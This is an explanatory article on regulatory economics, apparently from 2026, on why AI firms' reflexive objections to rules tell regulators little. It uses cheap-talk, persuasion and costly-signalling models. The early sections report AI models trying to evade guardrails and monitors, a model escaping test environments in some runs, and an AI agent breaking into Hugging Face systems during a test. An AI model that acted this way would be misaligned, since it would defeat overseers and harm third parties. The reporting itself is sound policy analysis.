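# How Blanket Opposition to AI Rules Affects What Regulators Learn About AI Risk

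## What regulators need to know about AI risk, and who tells them

Blanket opposition to AI rules is the practice of objecting to proposed rules on artificial intelligence at about the same rate whatever the rules contain. An agency or legislative committee that wants to know how dangerous an AI system is, or what a testing requirement would cost, mostly has to ask interested parties. These are the companies that build such systems, their trade associations, and safety groups, meaning non-profits that campaign or do research to reduce severe risks from AI. If one of these parties objects to everything, the regulator learns almost nothing about a particular proposal from its objection, and may overlook the objection when it is right.

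### What regulators cannot see for themselves

An interested party may know things the regulator does not about what AI systems can do, what has gone wrong with them, what a rule would cost, whether anyone can technically comply with it, and where its drafting is mistaken. Outsiders can check some of this far more easily than the rest.

Capabilities and incidents are the hardest to check. Callander (2025) points out in *Regulating AI* that the harms of a new technology tend to show up only once people use it. The firms building it may see them coming first. Callander cites a theoretical model, built with Li, in which AI firms have better information about harms than the policymaker does. In the model, the policymaker struggles to get that information from firms that hope to profit from AI, and struggles more as market competition increases.

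When a company releases a model, customers complain about it, researchers test it, and journalists and competitors examine it, so a regulator learns something even if the company volunteers nothing. A model that only the company's own staff use gets none of this outside scrutiny. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, conclude that regulators have no reliable independent way to find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or what the company uses them for. The public version of a model is also a poor guide to the internal one, because companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let these versions change code or launch training runs.

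Legal powers to demand documents help only if officials know what to ask for and whom to ask. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial protocols before testing begins. As of January 2026, the closest equivalents for AI were state laws in California and New York, which require large developers to submit confidential summaries of their internal risk assessments, but not the underlying data.

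A great deal may be out of view. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than anything on sale. Anonymous testimony deserves some caution, but the claim about the models' power has public support. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

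The record of things going wrong is harder to interpret. Two months earlier, Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models had tried to do things like slip past guardrails or monitors or break out of test environments. Many of these were not yet public. The total includes both successful and failed attempts, and both real-world events and tests that the companies had built to provoke misbehaviour. Most of the episodes are not known to have caused harm. Anthropic had published results showing that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sealed test environment in 1.5% of runs, in experiments where it could not finish the task any other way. Companies make hundreds of thousands of test runs, so a small percentage and an enormous count can describe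 the same behaviour. To judge how worrying either figure is, a regulator would need to know what the tests were, and the companies have that information.

Even the victim of an incident may be unable to work out what happened. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into some of its systems, but it did not know which model the agent was running. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agent was its own and had been running an unreleased model in a cybersecurity test, according to the timeline in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026).

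California has since sued OpenAI over this and other incidents. The state alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and that it answered subpoenas largely with public material, blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replies that it published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, and has engaged constructively with the attorney general. A court may reject the state's allegations, but if they are true, even a subpoena does not quickly get a regulator the facts.

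A company may have good-faith reasons for secrecy, and Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) list some in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* Figures on how a company divides its computing power could reveal its research plans to rivals, and a full description of its safeguards could help an attacker, or a misbehaving model, get around them. They suggest that companies publish summaries and give the sensitive detail to regulators or trusted third parties. They also note that no standard procedure exists for reporting on internal models, so a company that wanted to be open would still have to decide for itself what to disclose.

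The companies' own knowledge is also incomplete. Charnock and colleagues mention a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. The insiders who spoke to Mills for the November article disagreed about whether anyone can fix the problem of controlling the most advanced models. A regulator who learned everything the companies knew would still be uncertain about questions like that.

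Cost and feasibility are somewhat easier to check. A company knows its own engineers' time and computing bills better than any official does, but it can only forecast the cost of a rule that does not yet exist, and its forecast can be wrong too. Charnock and colleagues propose, among other things, that developers report how their internal models score on two public tests relevant to automating AI research. A company could truthfully object that these tests are hard to run reliably and use a lot of computing power. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this but judge the burden modest because developers already publish such scores when they release a model, a fact an official could have checked in public documents.

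Drafting mistakes are the least private information of all. Kwon and Casper found that the California and New York laws both attach duties to models that a company uses "extensively" in-house, but neither defines the word. They also found that a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, bans non-compliant deployment but defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so the ban doesn't cover systems kept in-house. They found these problems by reading the texts closely. An engineer at an AI company might find others, because she knows where a legal definition doesn't match how people build models. Once she points to the clause, the regulator can reread it and see whether she is right, so it hardly matters who employs her.

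### How advice reaches the people who write rules

In the United States, most federal rules go through notice and comment, the default procedure under the Administrative Procedure Act. The agency first publishes a notice of the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice must identify the rule's legal authority and give either its terms or its subject, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2021).

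Anyone may then comment, including companies, campaign groups and private citizens. The statute doesn't set a length for the comment period. Agencies typically allow at least 30 days, and Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) notes that a presidential order recommends at least 60. The comments go into the docket, the proposed rule's public file, where rivals and researchers can read them.

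The agency must review the comments it receives and respond to the "significant" ones. The Office of the Federal Register (2014) explains that agencies answer substantive points, often grouping similar ones together, and may issue a supplemental proposal or drop the rule in response to a new issue. The agency does not treat comments as votes, so in principle one letter with a good argument should carry more weight than a thousand that only state opposition. If the agency goes ahead, it publishes a final rule, usually with its responses attached.

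People whom the rule harms can then challenge it in court, and a judge can set it aside as arbitrary. According to George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, courts have read the statute as requiring agencies to respond to material information they receive. A serious point that the agency fails to answer can therefore become a ground for a lawsuit. This gives company lawyers a reason to file every available objection, including weak ones they don't expect to persuade anybody. Some of what looks like reflexive opposition in a docket may be filed for this reason, but that doesn't make it any more informative.

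Agencies can sometimes skip the proposal, for instance in an emergency or for other "good cause". They often invite comments on these expedited rules anyway, but *Federal Rulemaking*, from Congress's audit office (GAO), notes that they do not always respond to the comments.

Much advice on AI reaches governments through less formal channels. An agency can issue a request for information, which asks open questions before the agency has proposed anything. Respondents have no text to object to, and the agency doesn't have to answer them. On bills, companies and campaigners send letters to legislators, testify at hearings and meet staff in private. Legislators don't have to respond either, and a private meeting may leave no public record. The California and New York laws on frontier models went through this legislative process, so nobody had to sort the good objections from the bad in writing.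 In the European Union, the Commission publishes calls for evidence and runs public consultations on planned laws and guidance. It usually summarises the replies, but it has no general duty, of the kind US courts enforce, to answer each significant point.

All these channels are open to manipulation. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) use the term "information capture" for cases where industry shifts policy against the public interest by steering which problems officials discuss, withholding or selectively sharing facts, or flooding officials with near-identical messages. Experts raised the control of information in nine of their 17 interviews on US AI policy. The paper also treats industry advice as necessary because it gives regulators expertise they lack. Most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured in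 early 2024.

### When an objection is informative

A blanket opponent objects to rules regardless of their content, so frequent objections alone don't identify one. Suppose two trade associations each objected to eighteen of the last twenty proposed rules. The first let two pass for reasons unrelated to their content; perhaps its staff were busy. The second let two pass because they required only documents that its members already produce. Only the first is a blanket opponent, while the second is selective but has a low tolerance for compliance costs. A regulator can infer from the second association's silence that a rule is probably cheap to comply with and, more weakly, from its objection that a rule probably is not.

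A group that objected to all twenty proposals might have accepted a better one, since all twenty may have been bad. Regulators cannot rule this out from the group's record alone. Conditional objections, which name the changes that would end them, can help. A company that writes "we would support this if the reporting deadline were fifteen days instead of three" tells the regulator which part of the rule it objects to. The regulator can then test the claim by making the change and seeing whether the opposition stops.

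A safety group that calls every bill too weak, or backs every restriction regardless of what it would achieve, tells a regulator as little as a trade association that calls every bill ruinous.

In the economics of advice, cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make without spending or risking anything and that nobody can check when it is made. "This rule will drive AI research abroad" is usually cheap talk, but a set of test logs that the regulator can inspect is not. One comment often contains both, so a blanket opponent's letter can still be worth reading for a cost table or for a faulty definition it identifies in the rule, even if the regulator learns nothing from the fact that the group objects.

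In this literature, bias is the gap between the policy an adviser wants and the policy the regulator would choose with the same facts. An adviser can be biased without being dishonest or mistaken. A company that bears the costs of a rule while the public gets most of the benefit will tend to want less regulation than the regulator does. A safety group that would accept almost any cost for a small reduction in risk is biased toward more regulation.

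The likelihood ratio measures how informative a message is. It is how often an adviser sends the message when its claim is true, divided by how often the adviser sends it when the claim is false. If a company warns that a rule is unworkable far more often when the rule is unworkable than when it is workable, the warning should change the regulator's belief a lot. If the company gives the warning equally often in both cases, the ratio is one, and the warning should not change her belief, even when it happens to be true.

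To decide whether an adviser's objection should change her view of a proposed rule, a well-informed regulator needs some idea of how often that adviser would object to a sound one. This is hard to find out because she can't be sure which proposals are sound, and the adviser holds some of the facts that would settle it.

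## One adviser: when an objection stops informing

### A numerical model of an objection

Suppose that 30 of every 100 rules an agency proposes are harmful, meaning they would do more harm than good, and the other 70 are workable. The regulator can't tell which are which. She thinks adopting a harmful rule is as bad as dropping a workable one, so she drops a rule only if the probability that it is harmful exceeds 0.5. Without advice, she adopts every rule and is wrong 30 times in 100.

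Now an AI company that knows which rules are harmful offers its advice. It objects to every harmful rule. It also objects to a fraction b of the workable ones, because it would bear the cost of complying with them. Once the company has objected to a rule, the probability that the rule is harmful is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7b)

This is the share of rules that are harmful and draw an objection, divided by the share of all rules that draw an objection. If b is 0.1, the company objects to 37 rules in 100, and 30 of those are harmful. The probability of harm after an objection is then 0.81, and the regulator drops the rule. If b is 0.9, the company objects to 93 rules in 100, of which 30 are harmful, and the probability is 0.32. If b is 1, the company objects to every rule, and the probability stays at 0.3, the same as before the objection.

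Objections stop affecting her decisions well before b reaches 1. The probability of harm given an objection falls to 0.5 when b is 3/7, or about 0.43. Beyond that point, an objection still raises her estimate of the probability of harm a little, but not enough for her to drop the rule. A company with a b of 0.45 objects to fewer than half of the workable rules, which hardly looks like blanket opposition, but its objections don't change her decisions.

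The 3/7 figure depends on her treating the two mistakes as equally bad. If a rule guards against a catastrophe, she may want to be 80% sure that it is harmful before she gives it up. The company's objections then no longer change her decision once b passes about 0.11. An opponent has to be more selective to influence a regulator who is more afraid of going without a rule.

Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, find a similar cutoff in a model where projects vary continuously from very bad to very good. Their policymaker leans towards going ahead and asks an adviser for a yes or a no. If the adviser is too strongly biased against the project, the policymaker ignores a "no", because she would want too many of the projects the adviser rejects. Under their assumptions, the cutoff comes where the adviser rejects twice as many projects as the policymaker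 would with the same facts. The example above has the same cutoff, since the company's objections lose their effect when it objects to 60 rules and 30 are harmful.

### When silence is the informative message

If the agency has been drafting badly and 60 rules in 100 are harmful, a regulator with no advice now drops all 100, and is wrong about the 40 workable ones. An objection can only confirm her decision to drop a rule, but silence can change it. The company objects to every harmful rule, so when it is silent she knows the rule is workable and adopts it. With a b of 0.9, the company is silent on only four rules in 100, but she reverses her decision on all four.

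| b (share of workable rules the company objects to) | 30% of rules harmful: probability of harm after an objection | Wrong decisions per 100 | 60% of rules harmful: probability of harm after an objection | Wrong decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 7 | 0.94 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 21 | 0.83 | 12 |
| 3/7 | 0.50 | 30 | 0.78 | 17 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 30 | 0.63 | 36 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 30 | 0.60 | 40 |

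If she initially favours the rules, the company becomes useless to her at 3/7, but if she initially doubts them, it keeps some value up to 1. A company that objects almost automatically can therefore be worth consulting on one agenda but not on another.

Real silence is harder to interpret than this, since a company may say nothing because nobody there read the proposal. Explicit support from a habitual opponent is better evidence, and it enters the calculation in the same way.

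### Why an adviser objects too often

Blanket opposition is a poor strategy for a company that wants rules dropped. In the first example, a company that objects to every rule gets none dropped, while one that keeps b just under 3/7 would get nearly 60 of every 100 dropped.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) reaches the same figures with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate and must report the result honestly. His best choice is an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three-sevenths of the innocent. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants. She knows that half of those she convicts are innocent, but a 50% chance of guilt is enough for her to convict.

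The prosecutor gets this result only because the law makes him report whatever he finds. A company writing comments has no such obligation. Suppose it did hold b at 0.4 for a while and the regulator came to act on its objections. Each time a workable but expensive rule was proposed, the company could object without penalty and would probably kill the rule. As it objected to more of these rules, b would pass 3/7 and the regulator would stop listening.

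Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, proves a general version of this. If a sender wants the same action whatever the facts, and can say anything at no cost, then no message can move a rational listener towards that action. If a message did work, the sender would send it whatever the facts, so it would carry no information. One would expect a company in this position to oppose every rule, unless costs, checkable evidence or concern for its reputation restrain it. This requires only that the company prefer every rule gone and take each decision as it comes, not that it be foolish or especially cynical.

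Little's result applies to a sender whose wishes don't depend on the facts at all. That probably describes few AI companies. Most would want a dangerous flaw in a widely used model reported faster than a trivial one, for instance, even if they always wanted a bit more time than the regulator would give them. An adviser like that can give the regulator useful but imprecise information.

### Why advice becomes coarse

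Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much an adviser can convey when it partly agrees with the person it advises. Economists call their simplest case uniform-quadratic. Suppose the best deadline for the regulator to set for reporting a certain kind of AI incident is somewhere between 0 and 30 days, with every value equally likely. The company knows the best deadline but wants one that is 1.5 days longer. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the deadline it wants and the one the regulator sets, so big misses hurt much more than small ones. On Crawford and Sobel's scale, which runs from 0 to 1, the company's bias is 1/20.

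The company can't credibly report the exact number. If the regulator believed the company, it would say 11.5 days when the right deadline was 10. She would learn to subtract 1.5, so the company would add 3, and so on. No amount of padding is stable, because the company always gains by adding a little more than she subtracts.

Rough categories can be stable. Suppose the company says only "short", "medium" or "long", and she understands these to mean 0 to 4 days, 4 to 14 days and 14 to 30 days. She sets the deadline at the middle of the range she hears, which is 2, 9 or 22 days. If the right deadline is 3 days, the company wants 4.5. It truthfully says "short" because that gets it 2 days, which is 2.5 too few, while exaggerating to "medium" would get it 9, which is 4.5 too many.

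The cut points must fall exactly where a truthful company is indifferent. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, sets out this condition for the general model. If the right deadline is 4 days, the company wants 5.5, which is 3.5 days from both 2 and 9. If it is 14 days, the company wants 15.5, which is 6.5 days from both 9 and 22. The cuts at 4 and 14 days are 2/15 and 7/15 of the 30-day range.

The three ranges are 4, 10 and 16 days long. In the uniform-quadratic case, each range is longer than the one before by four times the bias, which here is 4 × 1.5 = 6 days. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to build a benchmark for the honesty of language models. The company can't use a fourth word because four ranges, each 6 days longer than the last, would take up more than 36 days, and there are only 30.

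Hearing only "short", "medium" or "long" still helps the regulator a good deal. With no advice, the regulator would set the deadline at 15 days, with a root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared miss) of 8.7 days. With the advice, the error falls to 3.8 days. The company gains too, because a regulator who is guessing often misses the company's preferred deadline by a wide margin.

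A company that wanted 6 extra days could credibly send only two messages, one for deadlines of 0 to 3 days and the other for deadlines of 3 to 30. Nine times out of ten it would ask for the longer deadline, and the regulator would learn very little. The tenth time, she would know the right deadline to within three days.

At a bias of 7.5 days, or 1/4 on the original scale, the second range would have to be 30 days longer than the first, which leaves no room for a first range. The only remaining message carries no information. Crawford and Sobel's adviser still agrees with the regulator that graver incidents call for shorter deadlines, and the deadline it wants still moves day for day with hers. Cheap talk fails anyway, because the company would say "long" even when the right deadline was close to zero.

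The exact fractions belong to this special case, but the division into ranges holds for a much wider class of preferences and probabilities. Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the original proof that such outcomes exist and supplied a correct one, so the theorem stands. A harder problem for anyone applying it is that, as Sobel explains, cheap talk always has an uninformative equilibrium as well. If the regulator ignores what the company says, the company has no reason to match its words to the facts, and if it doesn't, she is right to ignore them. This can happen even when the two want the same thing.

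Uninformative comments do not prove that a company's interests are far from the public's. An association may have started filing the same letter against every proposal because it believed nobody at the agency was reading, and the agency may have stopped reading because of the letters. Under some further assumptions, Crawford and Sobel show that before the adviser learns the facts, both sides would prefer the outcome with the most ranges. But neither side gains anything by changing its behaviour alone, so they may remain in the uninformative outcome.

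### Advice against the adviser's interest

The ranges in the deadline example are narrowest for short deadlines, which the company likes least. When the company says "short", against its own interest, the regulator can place the right deadline within a 4-day range. When it says "long", she can place it only within a 16-day range. The pattern would be reversed for a safety group that always wanted a deadline 1.5 days shorter than she did. Its calls for a short deadline would be vague, but if it agreed to a long one, she would know that the right deadline was between 26 and 30 days.

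Calvert (1985), in *The Value of Biased Information*, argued that it can be rational for a decision maker to consult advisers who share her leanings, although this is usually seen as closed-minded. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies the argument to foreign policy: when an adviser known to favour a kind of proposal unexpectedly opposes one, the leader gets a warning that a neutral adviser could not have given her.

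The reason is easier to see in the numerical model's example of an agency with 30 harmful rules in 100, where the regulator leans towards adopting. A safety group that is very keen on regulation might support every workable rule and 60% of the harmful ones. It would object to only 12 rules in 100, all of them harmful, and listening to it would cut the regulator's mistakes from 30 to 18. The company with a b of 0.9 correctly objects to all 30 harmful rules, but listening to it doesn't reduce her mistakes. If 60 rules in 100 were harmful and she leaned towards dropping them, she should instead look for unexpected support from the company.

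In Letterie and Swank's model, the ideal adviser is still one with exactly the policymaker's own leaning, not a heavily biased one, but they assume that all advisers are equally competent. That assumption fails for AI, because companies know much more about their own systems than outsiders do. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) studies a leader who must weigh an aligned adviser against one who is better informed but more biased. If the informed adviser is biased enough, the leader does without them. How much bias a regulator should tolerate from a company therefore depends on how much more the company knows, which is hard to judge from outside.

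*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) uses two examples from international mediation to motivate a formal model. In 1982 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri dismissed the warning, which was true. Haig sympathized with Britain, so he would have had reason to give the same warning if Britain had been bluffing. In 1999, while NATO was preparing a ground invasion, a Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, went to Belgrade, and a Russian source recalled telling the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat seriously. Russia was Serbia's friend, and Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. The two cases were chosen to illustrate a theory, so they are weak evidence for it. Kydd also cites an opposing view that Russia had by then stopped siding with Milosevic and that the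 threat of invasion made little difference.

Kydd's model also implies that neutral experts may not solve the problem. A mediator who cares only about avoiding war has a reason to tell each side that the other will fight, whether or not it is true, because frightened parties make concessions. A policy institute that mainly wanted AI companies and legislators to reach a deal could similarly be tempted to tell the legislators that the companies could not tolerate a strict bill, and to tell the companies that the legislators would never accept a weak one.

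How much a regulator can learn from a statement against interest also depends on how well she understands the speaker's interests. If a large company supports a costly licensing rule that would cost its smaller rivals even more, she may mistake ordinary self-interest for a concession.

### What correct discounting can and cannot do

A regulator who knows b has some protection. A rational listener's beliefs, averaged over all the messages she might receive, must equal the belief she started with, as Little shows. If b is 0.1, for example, she puts the probability of harm at 0.81 for the 37 rules that draw objections and at zero for the other 63, and the average is 0.3. An adviser can't make her more pessimistic about rules in general, because its silences must offset any alarm its objections cause. Nor can it leave her with more than the 30 mistakes she would make alone, because she can ignore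 it.

If the company objects to every rule, it is rational for the regulator to ignore its objections, but also reasonable to predict that she will regret it. Of every 100 rules, 30 are harmful and go into force even though the company's objections to them were correct.

The adviser can still have influence even when the regulator is protected on average. With b just under 3/7, the regulator makes about as many mistakes as she would with no advice, but she now drops nearly 30 workable rules instead of adopting 30 harmful ones. By her own reckoning she is about as well off as before, while the company has got rid of nearly 60 rules.

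All of this assumes that she has b right. Suppose she thinks it is 0.1 when it is really 0.9. She drops all 93 rules that the company objects to, 63 of which were workable, and makes more than twice as many mistakes as she would have made with no advice. If she instead treats a selective critic as a blanket opponent, she adopts everything and makes 30 mistakes where she could have made 7. In this example, trusting the company too much adds more mistakes than trusting it too little, 33 compared with 23.

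### Telling sincere from automatic opposition

She can't read b off the company's record. If a share h of proposals is harmful, the company's overall rate of objection is

h + (1 − h)b

She observes only the objection rate, which depends on two numbers she doesn't know. A rate of 93% fits a company that objects to nine in ten workable rules when 30% of proposals are harmful. It fits equally well a perfectly honest company when 93% of proposals are harmful, or a mixed case in which 65% are harmful and b is 0.8.

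People tend to interpret the objections according to what they already believed about the proposals. A regulator who is confident that most of her drafts are sound will see a reflexive opponent, while the company's lawyers, who think the drafts are terrible, will see a series of accurate warnings. Further objections to similar proposals do little to bring their views closer.

The regulator needs to know whether the adviser's position would change with the contents of the rule. Learning that the company is sincere would not tell her that. A lobbyist who honestly believes that every AI rule does more harm than good tells her no more about a particular rule than one who objects for money.

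To find out, she needs proposals of different quality. Suppose outside reviewers can sort her proposals, imperfectly, into a bad pile where 80% are harmful and a good pile where 10% are. A selective company with a b of 0.1 will object to 82% of the bad pile and 19% of the good one. A near-automatic opponent with a b of 0.9 will object to 98% and 91%. The objection rate drops by 63 points between the piles for the selective company and by 7 for the near-automatic opponent. She can learn more from this drop than she could from the overall level of opposition. If she can trust the reviewers' sorting, she can work out b from the drop.

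Most of the evidence comes from the good pile. An objection to a rule from that pile is 4.8 times as likely to come from the near-automatic opponent as from the selective one, compared with only 1.2 times for a rule from the bad pile. If a proposal is certain to be harmful, both companies object and she learns nothing about either.

Real records are an imperfect basis for this test. If a company gets the worst proposals withdrawn in private meetings, those proposals never appear in its public record, and neither do flawed drafts that an agency fixed before publication. A regulator who expects opposition to anything she writes may ask for more than she wants so that she has something to concede. Her published drafts are then worse than the rules she has in mind, and an honest critic will object to them as often as one who objects to everything. A company that knows she is tracking its objections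 can leave a few harmless rules unopposed to look selective. Reviewers who sort proposals by quality may also need facts about costs and capabilities that only the companies have.

A conditional objection avoids some of these problems because a regulator can redraft the rule to meet it without knowing whether either version is good. She only needs to know that the new version removes the fault the company complained about. If the company opposes the new version just as strongly, that fault was not its only reason for objecting, and may not have been a reason at all.

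## What makes an objection credible in theory

A regulator can redraft a rule to see whether an opponent withdraws its objection, but this takes time, and she may get only one chance to pass the rule. She would rather know whether to believe the objection when it arrives. Economists have studied several things that can make an interested party believable: the speaker gave something up to make the claim, somebody can check it, the speaker has a reputation to protect, or a second audience is listening.

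### Paying to object

Suppose a rule would cost an AI company $50 million if it is harmful and $10 million if it is workable. The company knows which it is. The regulator doesn't, but she will drop the rule if she comes to think it is harmful. If objecting is free, the company saves money by stopping the rule in either case, so it always objects, and the regulator learns nothing from the objection about whether the rule is harmful.

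Now suppose she listens only to objections that cost 20 to make, perhaps because the company has to build and test a trial version of the compliance system. The company will spend 20 to save 50, but not to save 10. It therefore objects only to harmful rules, and she can believe its objections.

Any cost between 10 and 50 separates the two cases. At 60, the company would stay silent even about a harmful rule.

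The company is better off when it has to pay to object. If 30 rules in 100 are harmful and the regulator ignores free objections, she adopts all 100, which costs the company 30 × 50 + 70 × 10 = 2,200. When each objection costs 20, the company spends 600 objecting to the 30 harmful rules and 700 complying with the 70 workable ones, for a total of 1,300.

The example is a simple case of a lobbying model that Potters and van Winden published in 1992, in which the interests of the group and the policymaker partly conflict. Lobbying can inform the policymaker only if messages cost the group something and the group's preferences carry information in the "right direction". She may change her mind because of what she knows about the group, not because of what its message says. In the example, the regulator could ignore every argument in the company's letter. She needs to know only that the company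 spent 20, and that it would lose 50 from a harmful rule and 10 from a workable one.

The direction matters because the figures could be reversed. An effective safety rule might cost the company 50 by delaying a profitable but dangerous product, while a pointless one might cost it only 10 in paperwork. The company would pay 20 to stop the effective rule but not the pointless one. A regulator who took this spending as a sign that a rule was harmful would misjudge both rules.

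Weinreb and Ricart-Huguet (2014) found an outcome that the original analysis had missed, which arises when the cost of lobbying is intermediate and the policymaker already leans the company's way. If 60 rules in 100 are harmful, the company may pay to object to only 20 of those 60, because she will probably drop the others anyway. It then stays silent on 40 harmful rules and 40 workable ones, so she cannot tell from its silence whether a rule is harmful.

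Spending money can help make an objection credible even if nobody receives the money. Theorists call a purely wasteful expense "burned money", and *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) develops earlier work on how it can add to what an adviser conveys by cheap talk.

Campaign contributions can play the same role. In a model by Lohmann, a group whose interests match those of the policymaker's constituents gets a hearing without contributing and reports truthfully. A group whose interests conflict with theirs must contribute before she will believe it. Each group contributes little compared with what it hopes to gain, because it would rather let others pay to inform her. She still learns everything the groups know.

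### What spending may fail to show

Spending a large sum proves that the outcome matters to the spender, but it may prove nothing else. *Lobbying When the Decisionmaker Can Acquire Independent Information* (Rasmusen, 1993) describes a model by Ball in which an interest group pays a government that wants both the money and good policy. The payments reveal how much the group values the outcome, but the government may overspend to please the group.

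Bernhagen and Bräuninger give a real example in *Structural Power and Public Policy*. In August 1992, the building minister of the German state of Hesse ordered a phase-out of PVC, a common plastic, in future social housing. The industry predicted up to 10,000 job losses, bought full-page newspaper advertisements and gave thousands of workers paid leave to demonstrate. The labour time alone cost between €500,000 and €1 million. The government gave way and accepted a compromise in July 1993.

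The ban would have added about 2% to the cost of social housing, and it covered less than 15% of the state's construction market. But the industry feared that other states, and then the federal government, would copy it. Bernhagen and Bräuninger conclude that the industry would have claimed severe harm whether or not the rule was severe.

In the numerical example, stopping a workable rule might be worth 10 to a company with that fear because of the rule itself, and another 90 because of the rules that might follow. An objection costing 20 would then be worth making in every case. An AI company that spends heavily against a mild state bill may have the same worry about the other 49 states.

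The cost of objecting also affects rich and poor speakers differently. A leading AI company can easily spend 20 million dollars, while a small safety group couldn't raise that much to stop a rule it thought disastrous. A regulator who believed only expensive objections would miss most of what such a group knows. She should compare what a speaker spends with what that speaker would gain from a false objection.

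Charging the company too little to object may help it without helping the regulator. Suppose objecting costs 5, and 30 rules in 100 are harmful. In one stable outcome, the company objects to every harmful rule and to three-sevenths of the workable ones. That is the cutoff at which listening to the company no longer reduces the regulator's mistakes. She drops half of the rules it objects to and still makes 30 mistakes in 100, while the company's bill falls from 2,200 to 1,600.

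### Checking the claim

Even a small cost of objecting helps make objections credible if the regulator can check some of them. In Rasmusen's model, the lobbyist pays no penalty for lying, but he wastes what he spent on lobbying if the politician checks a false claim. Checking is costly too, so the politician does it only some of the time, and some bluffs succeed.

In the example, suppose that objecting still costs 5 and that checking an objection costs the regulator one-fifth as much as a wrong decision. In Rasmusen's equilibrium, the company objects to all 30 harmful rules and, as a bluff, to 7 or 8 of the 70 workable ones. The regulator checks half of the objections and makes about 4 mistakes across the 100 rules instead of 30. Her checks cost as much as another 4 mistakes, while investigating all 100 rules at the same cost per rule would have cost as much as 20.

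*Lobbying when the Decisionmaker can acquire independent information* (1997), a comment on Rasmusen's paper of the same title, identifies a plausible equilibrium that Rasmusen ignored and concludes that lobbying doesn't always fully replace the politician's own investigation.

Bernhagen and Bräuninger's second case shows how a regulator can check a claim that costs little to make. In 2002, the British government required the four largest banks in England and Wales to pay interest on small firms' current accounts or drop certain charges. The banks warned that this might hurt small firms, partly by making loans more expensive. A senior manager estimated that HSBC's lobbying over eighteen months cost less than a five-thousandth of what the rule would cost the bank each year. The Competition Commission found that the banks' returns were well above their cost of capital and rejected the warning.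 The banks soon settled. Two cases can only illustrate a model, but in this one the regulator had the figures it needed to check the warning.

### When silence counts as bad news

An adviser may volunteer its evidence if keeping quiet looks worse. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates this with a seller of boxed apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller may leave the number off the label but may not lie about it. If he labels a box "at least six", buyers should conclude it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, they should conclude the box is empty. So every seller with any apples does best to state the exact number.

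Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, applies similar reasoning to persuasion, with the example of a regulated firm and its regulator. If the regulator can detect any withholding, she should adopt "extreme skepticism" and assume that anything the firm withholds is very unfavourable. The firm's best reply is then to disclose everything.

An AI company might object, for example, that an incident-reporting rule would take thousands of staff hours a year. If the regulator knows that the company ran the same reporting system voluntarily last year and kept time records, but the company doesn't produce those records, she should assume the hours were few.

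This reasoning requires that the company can't forge the records, that she can verify them easily, and that she knows the company has them. The last condition is the most likely to fail with AI. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) considers why managers often withhold information such as earnings forecasts even when releasing it wouldn't affect the firm's future earnings. He argues that they can do so because investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news.

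Suppose that 10 of every 100 AI models have a dangerous capability, and that a company objects to a testing rule on the ground that its own model is harmless. If the regulator knows that the company has tested the model but won't show her the results, she can conclude that the model is dangerous. But if companies test only half of their models, and she can't tell which half, silence tells her much less. Companies publish the results for the 45 harmless models they tested. The other 55 consist of 5 dangerous models with hidden results and 50 untested models, 5 of which are dangerous. Silence then raises the probability of danger from 10% to only 18%, because the regulator can't distinguish the 5 models with hidden results from the 50 untested ones.

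A company that gains from the regulator's uncertainty may prefer not to test at all. It can also benefit from disclosing results selectively. Three clean test runs are reassuring if the company made only three, but not if it may have made three hundred and reported the best. Companies also have some good reasons for secrecy, so silence can be innocent.

More recent theory is somewhat more optimistic. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) studies an adviser who gathers information secretly and has limited ability to misreport it. The listener is as sceptical as possible and learns everything the adviser discovered, but she can't learn what the adviser chose not to find out.

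### Building and spending a reputation

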